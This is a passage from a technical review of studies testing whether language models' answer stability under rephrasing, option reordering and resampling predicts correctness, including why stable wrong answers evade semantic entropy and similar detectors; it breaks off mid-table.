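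They also combined stability with confidence by keeping only the answers that agreed across all five rephrasings, then ranking these by confidence. At an error rate of 20%, BLIP could answer 44% of the OK-VQA questions with stable answers, or about 18% of all OK-VQA questions. This was fewer than with confidence alone, which let it answer 25% of all the questions at the same error rate. A formula that weighs stability against confidence could still do better than a strict cut-off.

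Khan and Fu report that the method also worked when BLIP-2 was the target and the generator had only 200 million parameters. So a small model can write useful variants for a target more than 50 times its size. Khan and Fu did not try the harder task of predicting the target's errors from the small model's own answers.

### Why imperfect rephrasings worked

Many of the generated questions were not rephrasings. For example, one original question asked what two people were reaching for, and the answer was a frisbee. The generator produced "what game is the man playing?", which has a different meaning but the same answer.

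Khan and Fu argue that the new question should have the same answer as the original, but that it matters little whether it is a strict paraphrase. An image model converts the image and question into an internal representation, which it then uses to produce an answer. If both questions should have the same answer, a reliable model should place their representations in the region of its internal space that leads to that answer.

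Generating the question from the target's answer may also help, because a wrong answer can produce a question with a false premise. When Khan and Fu gave the generator a photograph of surfers and the answer "unicorns", it wrote "what animals are in the water?" A target model that had made such a mistake might well reply differently to this question, and its score would fall. The method would then catch the error because the question is odd, which isn't strictly a test of answer stability. Odd questions can also cause false alarms. The generator wrote "why are the people hungry?" from the answer "big sandwich", and a model that had correctly named the sandwich would lose a point for any sensible reply.

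### Hand-written paraphrases of factual questions

Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, avoided this problem by writing their paraphrases by hand. They started from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions in 16 categories. The questions in each category follow one template, such as "What is X's occupation?", so a few alternative templates per category produced more than 100,000 paraphrases. Five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters answered all of them with deterministic decoding.

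The researchers scored consistency as the average similarity between all pairs of answers to a question, measured with a model that turns text into vectors. "Politician" and "German politician" have a similarity of 0.70, so answers that partly agree get partial credit. Flan-T5-XXL, one of the five models, was more accurate in the categories where it was more consistent.

Part of this correlation probably comes from the number of plausible answers. There are few colours and sports, so an unsure model has fewer ways to be wrong or contradict itself than it does with film directors, where many more answers are possible. Religion was an exception in all five models, with answers that were consistent but often wrong.

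Consistency also failed to predict accuracy across models. MPT-Instruct2 and GPT-NeoX had the highest average accuracy, at 22% and 18%, but were the least consistent of the five.

Rabinovich and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a formula that turns several measurements into a probability, to predict whether a model would answer the original question correctly. It used the paraphrase consistency, the agreement among ten samples of the identical prompt, the question's category, and the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They report that it clearly outperformed their baselines. However, that result is for all four measurements together, and two of them, the category and the page views, describe the question rather than the model's answers. Fitting such a formula also requires a set of questions with known answers.

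### What stability adds to confidence

In *RE-PRESENT*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured stability as well as confidence. They gave 7,000 multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and then to five others with 14 to 32 billion. Each model reasoned briefly and then chose an option, using deterministic decoding.

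The stability test covered only disputed questions, on which at most three of the five models agreed. There were 2,027 of these for the smaller models. Each model answered them again in two altered forms, one with the options in reverse order and one with only the two options that the five models together rated highest. An answer counted as stable if the model chose the same option in both forms.

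For each answer, Xiong and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. They called an answer high-confidence if this was at or above the median, which was 0.982 for the smaller models. The smaller models' original answers were right at these rates:

| | Stable in both forms | Changed in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 64.3% | 36.4% |
| Low confidence | 53.8% | 24.5% |

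Stability made a larger difference to accuracy than confidence did. Stable answers with low confidence were right more often than unstable answers with high confidence. The larger models showed almost the same pattern, with 61.5% and 34.1% in the top row.

The 28-point gap in the top row overstates what stability adds, because some of it may come from differences in confidence that the two-way split hides. "High confidence" covers probabilities from 0.982 to 1, and an answer at 0.9999 is less likely to flip than one at 0.983. A stricter comparison uses all the available measurements to rank the answers. For the smaller models, signals from the original round, including confidence, gave an AUROC of 0.722. The stability signals alone gave 0.708, and both together gave 0.745. Stability therefore adds information that the first reply lacks, but it puts only about two more pairs in every hundred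 in the right order.

The two-option form can also force a model to change its answer, because its original answer may not be one of the two options the group preferred. A forced change shows that other models disagreed, not that this model was unsure. Reversing the options avoids this problem, and it still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Among the smaller models, 53.6% of the answers that stayed the same after the reversal were right, compared with 27.6% of those that changed.

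Xiong and colleagues also compared changing the question with asking it again unchanged. Few other studies compare the two procedures on the same questions and models. The table gives the AUROC of stability alone.

| Additional replies | 7–9B models | 14–32B models |
|---|---|---|
| Identical prompt, one run without random decoding | 0.614 | 0.641 |
| Identical prompt, one random sample | 0.624 | 0.629 |
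| Options reversed, one run | 0.656 | 0.645 |
| Identical prompt, two random samples | 0.647 | 0.646 |
| Options reversed, plus top two options, one run each | 0.697 | 0.679 |

(The first row is above 0.5 because the repeat run used different software, and small numerical differences were enough to change some answers.)

Changing the options worked better than repeating the prompt with the same number of queries. The last row's advantage over the row above it is partly due to the forced changes in the two-option form. Comparing one reversal with one repeat is cleaner, and there the advantage was at least 0.03 for the smaller models but at most 0.016 for the larger ones. For the larger models, then, repeating the prompt was nearly as informative as reordering the options. Xiong and colleagues did not test paraphrases, which might do better or worse than reordering.

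All these figures come from questions on which the models disagreed, so they provide little information about errors the models share. When all five smaller models agreed, their answer was wrong 4.5% of the time (about 150 questions). Asking those questions again corrected almost none of the errors.

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, merged stability and confidence into one score. They tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on 7,731 facts, such as where a person died. For each fact, they put every candidate answer into a sentence and took the candidate whose sentence the model gave the highest probability as the model's answer. They repeated this with five wordings of the sentence, which gave five answers, each with a probability.

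The researchers compared several confidence scores. Plain agreement is the share of the five wordings that produce the chosen answer. The merged score adds up the model's probabilities for that answer in those wordings and divides by five, so a wording that produces another answer contributes zero. If four wordings give Canberra, each with a probability of 0.9, and the fifth gives Sydney, plain agreement is 0.8 and the merged score is 0.72.

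The comparison uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always stating 0.5 gives 0.25. For Llama-3.1-8B, the merged score had a Brier score of 0.076, compared with 0.110 for plain agreement and 0.130 for the probability from a single wording. The merged score was the best for every model in the main comparison. With Gemma-7B, declining to answer when the merged score was below 0.1 raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points and rejected fewer than 30% of the questions.

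Kissling and colleagues conclude that plain agreement between answers is not enough to capture a model's confidence. Their figures support a milder conclusion, since plain agreement beat the single-wording probability for Llama-3.1-8B and most of the other models. But that comparison probably favored agreement. When the wordings disagreed, the researchers took the answer with the lowest probability as the model's answer. That answer is probably wrong more often than the majority answer, and giving low confidence to a wrong answer improves the Brier score. The single-wording probability had no such advantage. The comparison between plain agreement and the merged score is fairer because both were scored on the same answers, and the merged score did clearly better. Users should therefore combine stability with the model's probabilities when they can see them, and rely on agreement when they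 can see only text.

### Repeating the identical prompt

The studies discussed so far tested stability by changing the question given to the model. More of the evidence comes from resampling, in which the model answers the same prompt several times. This includes work by Xiao and colleagues on the consistency hypothesis, which holds that a reply is more likely to be correct if it resembles the model's other replies to that prompt.

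In *When Models Hesitate* (2026), Arana, Carandang and colleagues sent 130 prompts to two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, five times each at a temperature of 0.7, and graded the majority answer for each of the 520 combinations of prompt and model. All five answers agreed in 421 combinations, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. In the other 99, 61.6% of the majority answers were wrong. Accepting only unanimous answers raised accuracy from about 81% to 90.5% and kept answers for 81% of the combinations.

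This is a useful filter, but it missed 40 of the 101 errors because the answers were unanimous. The difference between the two groups also depends partly on the mix of tasks. The AUROC was 0.963 on prompts that set a rule for the reply, such as writing a sentence without digits, but only 0.680 on mathematics problems and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions. On the rule-following prompts, the researchers treated a program's verdict on each reply, "pass" or "fail", as the model's answer. Anyone who has such a program can read the verdict directly instead of measuring how often it changes. The lower figures are the relevant ones for answering questions.

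Arana and colleagues' measure performed about as well as their baseline, semantic entropy. The comparison isn't very informative because, as they note, the two calculations are practically the same when answers are numbers or option letters. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of 0.643 is uncertain because the model made so few errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.514 to 0.768.

An agent's runs can be compared by their actions as well as their final answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The models could search for documents, open them and submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times from the same starting prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions in each set of ten runs, and separately tested a rule that accepts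 an answer only if three runs agree on it.

| Model | Accuracy, at most 2 sequences | Accuracy, 4 or more sequences | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, 3 runs agree | Coverage, 3 runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 73.6% | 87.2% | 54% |

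Requiring three matching answers raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models. It hardly helped Gemini 3 Pro, which often reached the same wrong answer in all three runs. Variation in Gemini's action sequences was a better sign of error than variation in its answers, and the number of different sequences separated right from wrong answers better for Gemini than for any other model.

The best measure for each model detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. These figures are slightly inflated because Mehta picked the best measure after seeing the results. He also asked three of the models to rate their own confidence on a set of 100 questions. The ratings gave AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, close to what Wu and colleagues had found, while consistency gave 0.65 to 0.74. Adding the ratings to the consistency score did not improve it.

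### Question difficulty as a rival explanation

A hard question can make a model's answers both less stable and less accurate. Stability would then predict correctness across questions of varying difficulty, even if it didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones among equally hard questions.

Stable answers can be right more often than unstable ones solely because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. A model gets 95% of the easy ones right and is stable on 90% of them. It gets 40% of the hard ones right and is stable on 30% of them. Suppose also that within each half, stable and unstable answers are equally likely to be right. Over the whole test, stable answers are still right 81% of the time and unstable ones 47%. This 34-point gap is as large as some that researchers have measured.

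To check for this, Mehta sorted the questions by the four models' average success rate. On the 132 easy questions, the advantage of consistent over inconsistent ones shrank to 17 points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and it vanished for Claude. On the 32 questions of medium difficulty, it ranged from 7 to 34 points. On the 36 hard questions, the relationship reversed for three of the four models, for which consistency appeared to be a sign of error.

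The reversal came from the grading. Mehta's program marked 52 of the 61 consistent results on hard questions as wrong. About 30% of these were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul", and the rest were real errors that the models repeated. When he graded by the share of matching words instead, consistent tasks scored 9 to 16 points higher than inconsistent ones for all four models.

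Mehta also calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely inconsistency and correctness move together after allowing for difficulty. The correlation was still strong for Gemini (−0.49), but weak for GPT-5 and Llama (both −0.16) and absent for Claude (0.01). Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, since Claude was consistent and correct on 68% of the tasks, which left little variation to explain.

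This adjustment may overcorrect, because the measure of difficulty includes the success rate of the model under study. A question that the model gets wrong therefore counts as harder, and holding difficulty constant removes some of the variation in correctness that stability is supposed to predict. Rating each question by the success rates of the other three models would avoid this. The estimates within each group are also rough, since there are only 36 hard questions and 32 medium ones.

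*RE-PRESENT* provides some evidence from a narrower range of difficulty, since Xiong and colleagues kept only the questions on which their models disagreed. In all seven benchmarks, answers that stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed were more accurate than answers that changed. For the smaller models, the gap ranged from 9 points on MedMCQA's medical questions to 42 points on MathQA's mathematics problems. The questions they kept still differ in difficulty, but the narrower range makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole gap.

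Why stability works may not matter to someone who only wants to catch errors. If a user has a mixture of easy and hard questions and can't tell which are which, a score that picks out the hard ones is valuable. But a user whose questions are all hard should expect a lower AUROC than on a mixed benchmark. And if difficulty can be measured more easily, such as by the question's category or the number of people who look up its subject, stability has to improve on that measure to be worth computing.

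### A near-perfect correlation

A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum, reported a far stronger result than any of these studies did. Its author sent each prompt several times and compared the spread of the model's numerical answers with their average error. A straight line accounted for 99.5% of the variation (R-squared 0.995). However, the result covers only questions that followed one template, and the author removed the points where the model declined a screening question.

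The more serious weakness is that the two measures are linked by arithmetic. Suppose a model answers a question five times, and four answers are exactly right while the fifth is off by d. Then

mean error = d/5 = 0.2d

standard deviation = √[(4(d/5)² + (4d/5)²)/4] = d/√5 ≈ 0.45d

The mean error and the standard deviation are both proportional to d, so the mean error is always about 0.45 times the standard deviation. Such questions with different values of d therefore fall exactly on a straight line, with an R-squared of 1. But the most common answer is right on every question, so a user who takes it would have no errors to predict.

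Other mixtures of right and wrong answers give different ratios, as the table shows.

| Five answers | Mean error | Standard deviation | Mean error divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One off by d | 0.20d | 0.45d | 0.45 |
| Two off by d in opposite directions | 0.40d | 0.71d | 0.57 |
| Two off by d in the same direction | 0.40d | 0.55d | 0.73 |
| All five off by d in the same direction | d | 0 | undefined |

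The last row is a stable error, which has no spread. The correlation can stay high despite such errors because R-squared gives most weight to the largest values. For example, a model might answer 20 questions five times each. On ten of them, four answers are right and one is wrong, by 100 on the first question, 200 on the second and so on up to 1,000. On the other ten, all five answers are wrong by the same 10 units. The R-squared over the 20 questions is still 0.998. But the modal answer is right on exactly the ten questions where the model's answers vary, so stability would have an AUROC of 0, the worst possible score, as a predictor of whether the modal answer is right.

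The model in the LessWrong test may not have behaved this way, but an R-squared of 0.995 can't rule it out. Measuring the spread on five answers and the error on a sixth would remove the arithmetic link between them. If one answer in five is a stray, the sixth will be exactly right about 80% of the time, and most of the points will fall off the line. Any remaining correlation would be evidence that unstable answers come with errors.

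## Errors that stability does not reveal

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect stability score. Such stable errors made up 40 of the 101 errors in Arana and colleagues' data. Most research on stable errors resamples answers to a single wording of each question, so it does not test whether the model would repeat the error if the question were reworded.

### How a model comes to repeat a wrong answer

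The simplest cause of a stable error is a mistake that many people make. If the texts a model learned from mostly repeat it, training gives the wrong answer a high probability, and the model returns it whenever someone asks. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest that repeated errors may come from widespread misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced later, when models learn from example answers, but they tested neither explanation.

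In a multiple-choice question, one wrong option may look more plausible than the right one, often because the question writer intended it. Such an option can mislead many models at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A model can also misread the question and then answer its own version correctly. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) gives the example "Was Abraham Lincoln born on an even day?" People take this to mean the day of the month, and Lincoln was born on 12 February, so the answer is yes. A model may take it to mean the day of the year, and 12 February is the 43rd day, so a model that always reads the question this way will always answer no.

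Missing knowledge usually produces scattered guesses, but sometimes the question suggests one guess. Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked a model which sport Masahito Noto plays. It answered baseball three times, but the correct answer is football. Perhaps the Japanese name suggested a sport popular in Japan, but nobody has tested this. Darshan and colleagues did test whether the popularity of a question's subject explains which errors a model repeats, and found no support for it.

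Models can make stable errors even on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to such questions. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

### Semantic entropy and its blind spot

Semantic entropy, the entropy of replies grouped by meaning, is the best-known way to use resampling to warn of errors. According to Tan and colleagues, Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023. Suppose a model gives ten replies to one prompt about the capital of Australia. If six mean Sydney, three mean Canberra and one means Melbourne, the entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten mean the same city, the entropy is zero even if no two replies use the same words, and this is true whether the city is Canberra, the correct answer, or Sydney, a wrong one.

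To measure how much this matters, Tan and colleagues took the model's reply to each prompt without random decoding, then drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called an answer a self-consistent error if all 16 replies were wrong and meant the same thing. They called any other wrong answer an inconsistent error, even if 15 of the 16 replies matched.

They then tested four types of error detector on each kind of error, using equal numbers of errors from each. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

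| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the reply's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own probability that its reply is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal values | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones.

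The low figures follow almost entirely from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors for which all the replies agreed, so their entropy should be close to zero. No correct answer can have an entropy below zero. At best it ties with the error, and a tie counts as half. If every selected error had an entropy of exactly zero, the AUROC could not exceed 0.5, and it would fall further for every correct answer that showed some variation. (Two of the eight figures are slightly above 0.5, so some of the entropies must have been above zero.)

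The drop in the other rows is more informative because the definition did not guarantee it. Self-consistent errors look more like correct answers even in the model's internal values. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found some errors that combined low semantic entropy with a high probability for the wrong answer. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports the same problem in code, where small models often repeat a wrong program and semantic entropy stays low.

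Larger models do not seem to make fewer of these errors. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds in nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This matches the earlier invented example, where the improved model lost its scattered guesses and kept its misconceptions. The counts alone can't distinguish this explanation from another, which is that larger models vary less at the same temperature. Some errors that used to count as inconsistent would then pass the 16-reply test, and these could replace misconceptions that the larger model has corrected.

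### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited agreement on much harder questions, using 265,000 replies that 53 students on a graduate course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each question, a student sent the same prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

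For each batch of 50 replies, Ding compared the share that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve groups of batches but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The generally higher correlations on AIME fit the argument that errors scatter, since an AIME question has far more possible wrong answers than a GPQA question.

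On GPQA, agreement was least useful for the largest model:

| Model | Average modal share | Batches with a modal share of at least 0.8 | Wrong among these | Wrong among all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate. A user who accepted only GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers would leave 23% of the questions unanswered and reduce the error rate by just four percentage points. With GPT-4.1 mini, the same user would leave 38% unanswered and reduce the error rate by 12 points.

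For these figures, the students wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and one fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 again had the higher modal share (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right on 48% of the questions. Some GPQA questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make a stable correct answer look like a stable error.

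Ding also tried three newer models from Anthropic on 48 GPQA questions, with ten replies to each. Claude Opus 4.7 had a modal share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6's high-agreement answers were wrong only 20% of the time. Opus 4.7's overall accuracy was 58%, which is surprisingly low for a model that reasons before it answers, so some of these errors may come from the answer key or the grading.

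### Does reasoning concentrate the errors?

Models that reason at length before answering make fewer errors, but their remaining errors might be more stable. Comparing two different models can't settle this, because they also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026) used two open models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode, always from the same prompt.

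The measure is the chance that two wrong replies to a problem, picked at random, give the same answer. If n replies are wrong and n_a of them give the answer a, this is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if the wrong replies are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 7, four of the ten pairs match and C is 0.4.

Reasoning raised the average C for both models on all five benchmarks, typically by about 0.13. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on the mathematics problems of MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Reasoning also left fewer problems with wrong replies, and C might have risen because those were the problems with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that produced at least two wrong replies in both modes. Reasoning still raised C by about the same amount in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few problems left. The ten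 comparisons are not independent, because they share two models and five benchmarks.

This did little harm in practice because reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the replies were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement became a slightly worse guide to correctness. Its AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 with reasoning off and from 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning on, depending on the model and benchmarks. Ding's figures for GPT-4.1 mini are compatible with this. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the model's errors, but 28% of its high-agreement answers were still wrong.

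### Fixed and shifting preferences

Suppose 90% of the replies in a batch give the same wrong answer, 113. If the model's most common answer to this question is always 113, a second batch will look the same. But if its most common answer changes between batches, the next one may give mostly 47, and the disagreement would expose the error.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement on wrong answers a fixed preference could explain. Their method has four steps:

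1. Set aside one batch in which the modal answer was wrong.
2. Use the other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong one.
3. Simulate many batches of independent replies with those frequencies, and keep those in which the modal answer is wrong.
4. Divide the average modal share in the simulated batches by that in the real ones.

A ratio of 1 means that a fixed preference accounts for all the agreement. If the model's most common answer were 113 in two batches and 47 in a third, with a modal share of 0.9 in each, the ratio would be about 0.7, because the simulation mixes the two answers.

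For the GPT-4.1 models, the ratio was 0.81–0.93 on GPQA and 0.59–0.78 on AIME. So on multiple-choice questions, most of the wrong consensus looks like a steady pull towards one option, while on AIME a good deal of it varied from batch to batch. Zhang and colleagues then collected new replies from five open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.06 on both benchmarks, so for these models a fixed preference was enough. (Ratios slightly above 1 come from estimating the frequencies from only three batches.)

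The difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models may come from the prompts rather than the models. Zhang and colleagues gave each open model one fixed prompt, whereas different students wrote different prompts for GPT-4.1. Differences in wording could have caused the shifts between batches, as could unrecorded changes in GPT-4.1.

### How the blind spot varies between models

Darshan and colleagues studied how many errors repeat in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered factual questions from three benchmarks three times, with only the random choices changing. A question counted as an error if none of the three replies contained the right answer. The researchers called the error a "Ghost" if at least two replies agreed and "Flickering" if all three differed. Requiring two matching replies is a much looser test than Tan and colleagues' requirement of 16.

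Ghosts made up 59–77% of the errors of LLaDA, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 16–30% of those of Dream. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage over many passes instead of writing it word by word. The same question can produce a Ghost in one model and a Flickering error in another. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. When the researchers matched replies by whether each entailed the other, instead of by shared words, the Ghost share for LLaDA on one benchmark fell from 65% to 20%.

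Disagreement between replies had an AUROC of 0.80–0.96 for Flickering errors and 0.34–0.55 for Ghosts. Much of this gap comes from how the two groups are defined, as with Tan and colleagues' result. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed and scored the full replies by how much their vocabulary or overall meaning varied. The gap shrank to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. However, the same replies were still used for both the grouping and the score. A stricter test used 18 replies per question from LLaDA, nine to determine the group and the other nine to calculate the score. The gap was clear on two benchmarks and weak on the third.

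These results show how an average can hide a blind spot. AUROC is an average over pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so if s is the share of errors that are stable,

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on stable errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on other errors)

For LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77% of the errors were Ghosts and 23% were Flickering. Agreement detected Flickering errors very well, with an AUROC of 0.96, but detected Ghosts barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. The average of the two AUROCs, weighted by each kind's share of the errors, is 0.61, which is the overall figure that Darshan and colleagues report. That figure alone does not show how much detection differs between the two kinds of error.

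### Ten identical runs and the wrong genes

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, asked larger commercial models to pick genes from a table produced with DESeq2, a standard statistical program for finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions. Each row contained a gene's name and its statistics. The models needed no biology, since the prompts told them to use only the numbers in the table. Riasat ran each prompt ten times and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of genes in both divided by the number in either.

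| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the correct list, strict cut-off | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Overlap with the correct list, relaxed cut-off | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Overlap with the correct list, top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Overlap between repeated runs, top 20 borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the top-20 task, each of the three models repeated its own list in every run. Gemini's list was correct. GPT-5.2's list had an overlap of 0.14 with the correct one, which means that the two lists of 20 shared five genes. About 15 of GPT-5.2's genes were therefore wrong, and they were the same ones in every run.

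Claude failed even at the strict cut-off, which only required reading one column. In another task, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. A model that had not received the table properly might behave this way, so the result may be weak evidence about Claude's ability to select genes. But repetition can't reveal that kind of fault either. Checking whether each name appears in the table would have caught it.

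Riasat also compared two wordings of a ranking prompt. The lists they produced overlapped by 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. One wording stressed statistical significance and the other stressed the size of the effect, so the prompts differed in meaning as well as phrasing. A model that returned a different list may have been following the new emphasis.

### Would rewording break these errors?

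We found no direct test of whether rewording a question exposes wrong answers that a model gives consistently. To run one, researchers would collect wrong answers that a model repeats across many samples of one prompt, reword the questions, and count how often the answers change. They would need to do the same with repeated correct answers, because rewording can change those too. Suppose a model has 400 stable correct answers and 100 stable wrong ones. If rewording changes 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones, 50 answers change, and 30 of those were wrong. If it changes 30% of both, the answers that change are no more likely to have been wrong than the rest.

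Yang, Chen and Pitas give a theoretical account in which the share of rewordings that keep an answer equals the model's probability for that answer. Resampling at a temperature of 1 estimates the same probability. If the account is right, a model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples should also give it for nearly every paraphrase, whether or not it is correct.

Several experiments come close to a test, but their results conflict. Ding's students wrote their own prompts, so the instructions around a question varied, though the question itself presumably did not. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one student on half of the GPQA questions, and for every student who tried them on 28%. Confidently wrong means that its most common answer made up at least 80% of its replies and no more than 30% of the replies were right. More than half of these errors therefore recurred under all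 the prompts used. That overstates their persistence, because only about two or three students tried each question on average, and an error counts as recurring whenever only one student tried the question.

Reordering the options had a larger effect. Ding asked 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, with 50 replies to each version. GPT-4.1's modal answer had the same content in all three orders on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions therefore comes from a preference for a position, which resampling can't detect because it keeps the options in the same order. But these figures cover all modal answers, not only stable wrong ones, and reordering evidently changed some right answers too, since GPT-4.1 mini's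 accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after the shuffling.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer to a question changed between two batches. On GPQA it changed in 40% of cases, but in only 17% when at least 98% of the answers in a batch agreed. On AIME it changed in 82% of cases, and in 78% even when agreement was relatively high. The prompts could differ between batches, so changing the prompt may easily expose some wrong answers to open-ended mathematics problems, even if those answers look stable within a batch.

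Paraphrasing a question does change some wrong answers, including GPT-3's confident mistake about Jay-Z in Gao and colleagues' example. Faghih and colleagues found many cases where a model got the original question wrong but a paraphrase right. *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023) tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 122 common misconceptions, each with four paraphrases, and the models took the same stance in every reply on only about 55% of them. However, neither Faghih and colleagues nor the security study checked whether the errors had been stable under resampling.

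The cause of an error probably determines which change would expose it. Reordering the options should expose an error that depends on position. A paraphrase may fix a misreading. By its third rephrasing of the question about Lincoln's birthday, GPT-4 had settled on a clear explanation of "even day", although a benign perturbation should not add an explanation. A misconception seems to be the hardest error to change, because a paraphrase with the same meaning is still about the same false belief. BLIP's errors on adversarial questions show that many wrong answers stay the same after rewording.

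### What the signal can still do

A signal that misses stable errors can still rank the other answers well. In Tan and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. At those values, the overall AUROC would be about 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. GPT-4.1's low-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 48% for its high-agreement answers, so someone with time to check only some answers would expect to find more errors by starting with the unstable ones.

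Some low scores also reflect a limit that no signal could overcome. On a four-option question, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates the highest possible AUROC for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. Let a be its accuracy, c the chance of a lucky guess, and K = (a − c)/(1 − c) the share of questions it knows. Then

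highest AUROC = K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B answered 39% of the GPQA questions correctly, so the limit is 0.73. Agreement reached 0.61, which is less weak relative to that limit than to a perfect score of 1. GPT-4.1's result is weak even relative to its limit, which is 0.82 at an accuracy of 48%. Its rank correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Stopping once the replies reach a consensus can also save money. In a simulation on his data, Ding found that this rule used about 20 replies per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. The rule works despite stable errors because more samples of the same prompt would not have corrected them.

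Agreement can't guarantee a low error rate. A stricter threshold removes unstable answers, but even the strictest, which accepts only unanimous answers, leaves the stable errors in. A user who needs an error rate of 1% has to find evidence outside the model's repeated answers, such as a source document, a calculation or a second model.

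## Whether different models waver and err on the same questions

A small model can help predict a large model's errors only if the two are similar in some way, such as getting the same questions wrong, wavering on the same questions, or giving the same wrong answers. Each of these similarities can occur without the others, and some make the small model less useful as a surrogate.

### Three kinds of overlap

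Suppose two models each answer three questions five times.

| Question | Model A | Model B | What the models share |
|---|---|---|---|
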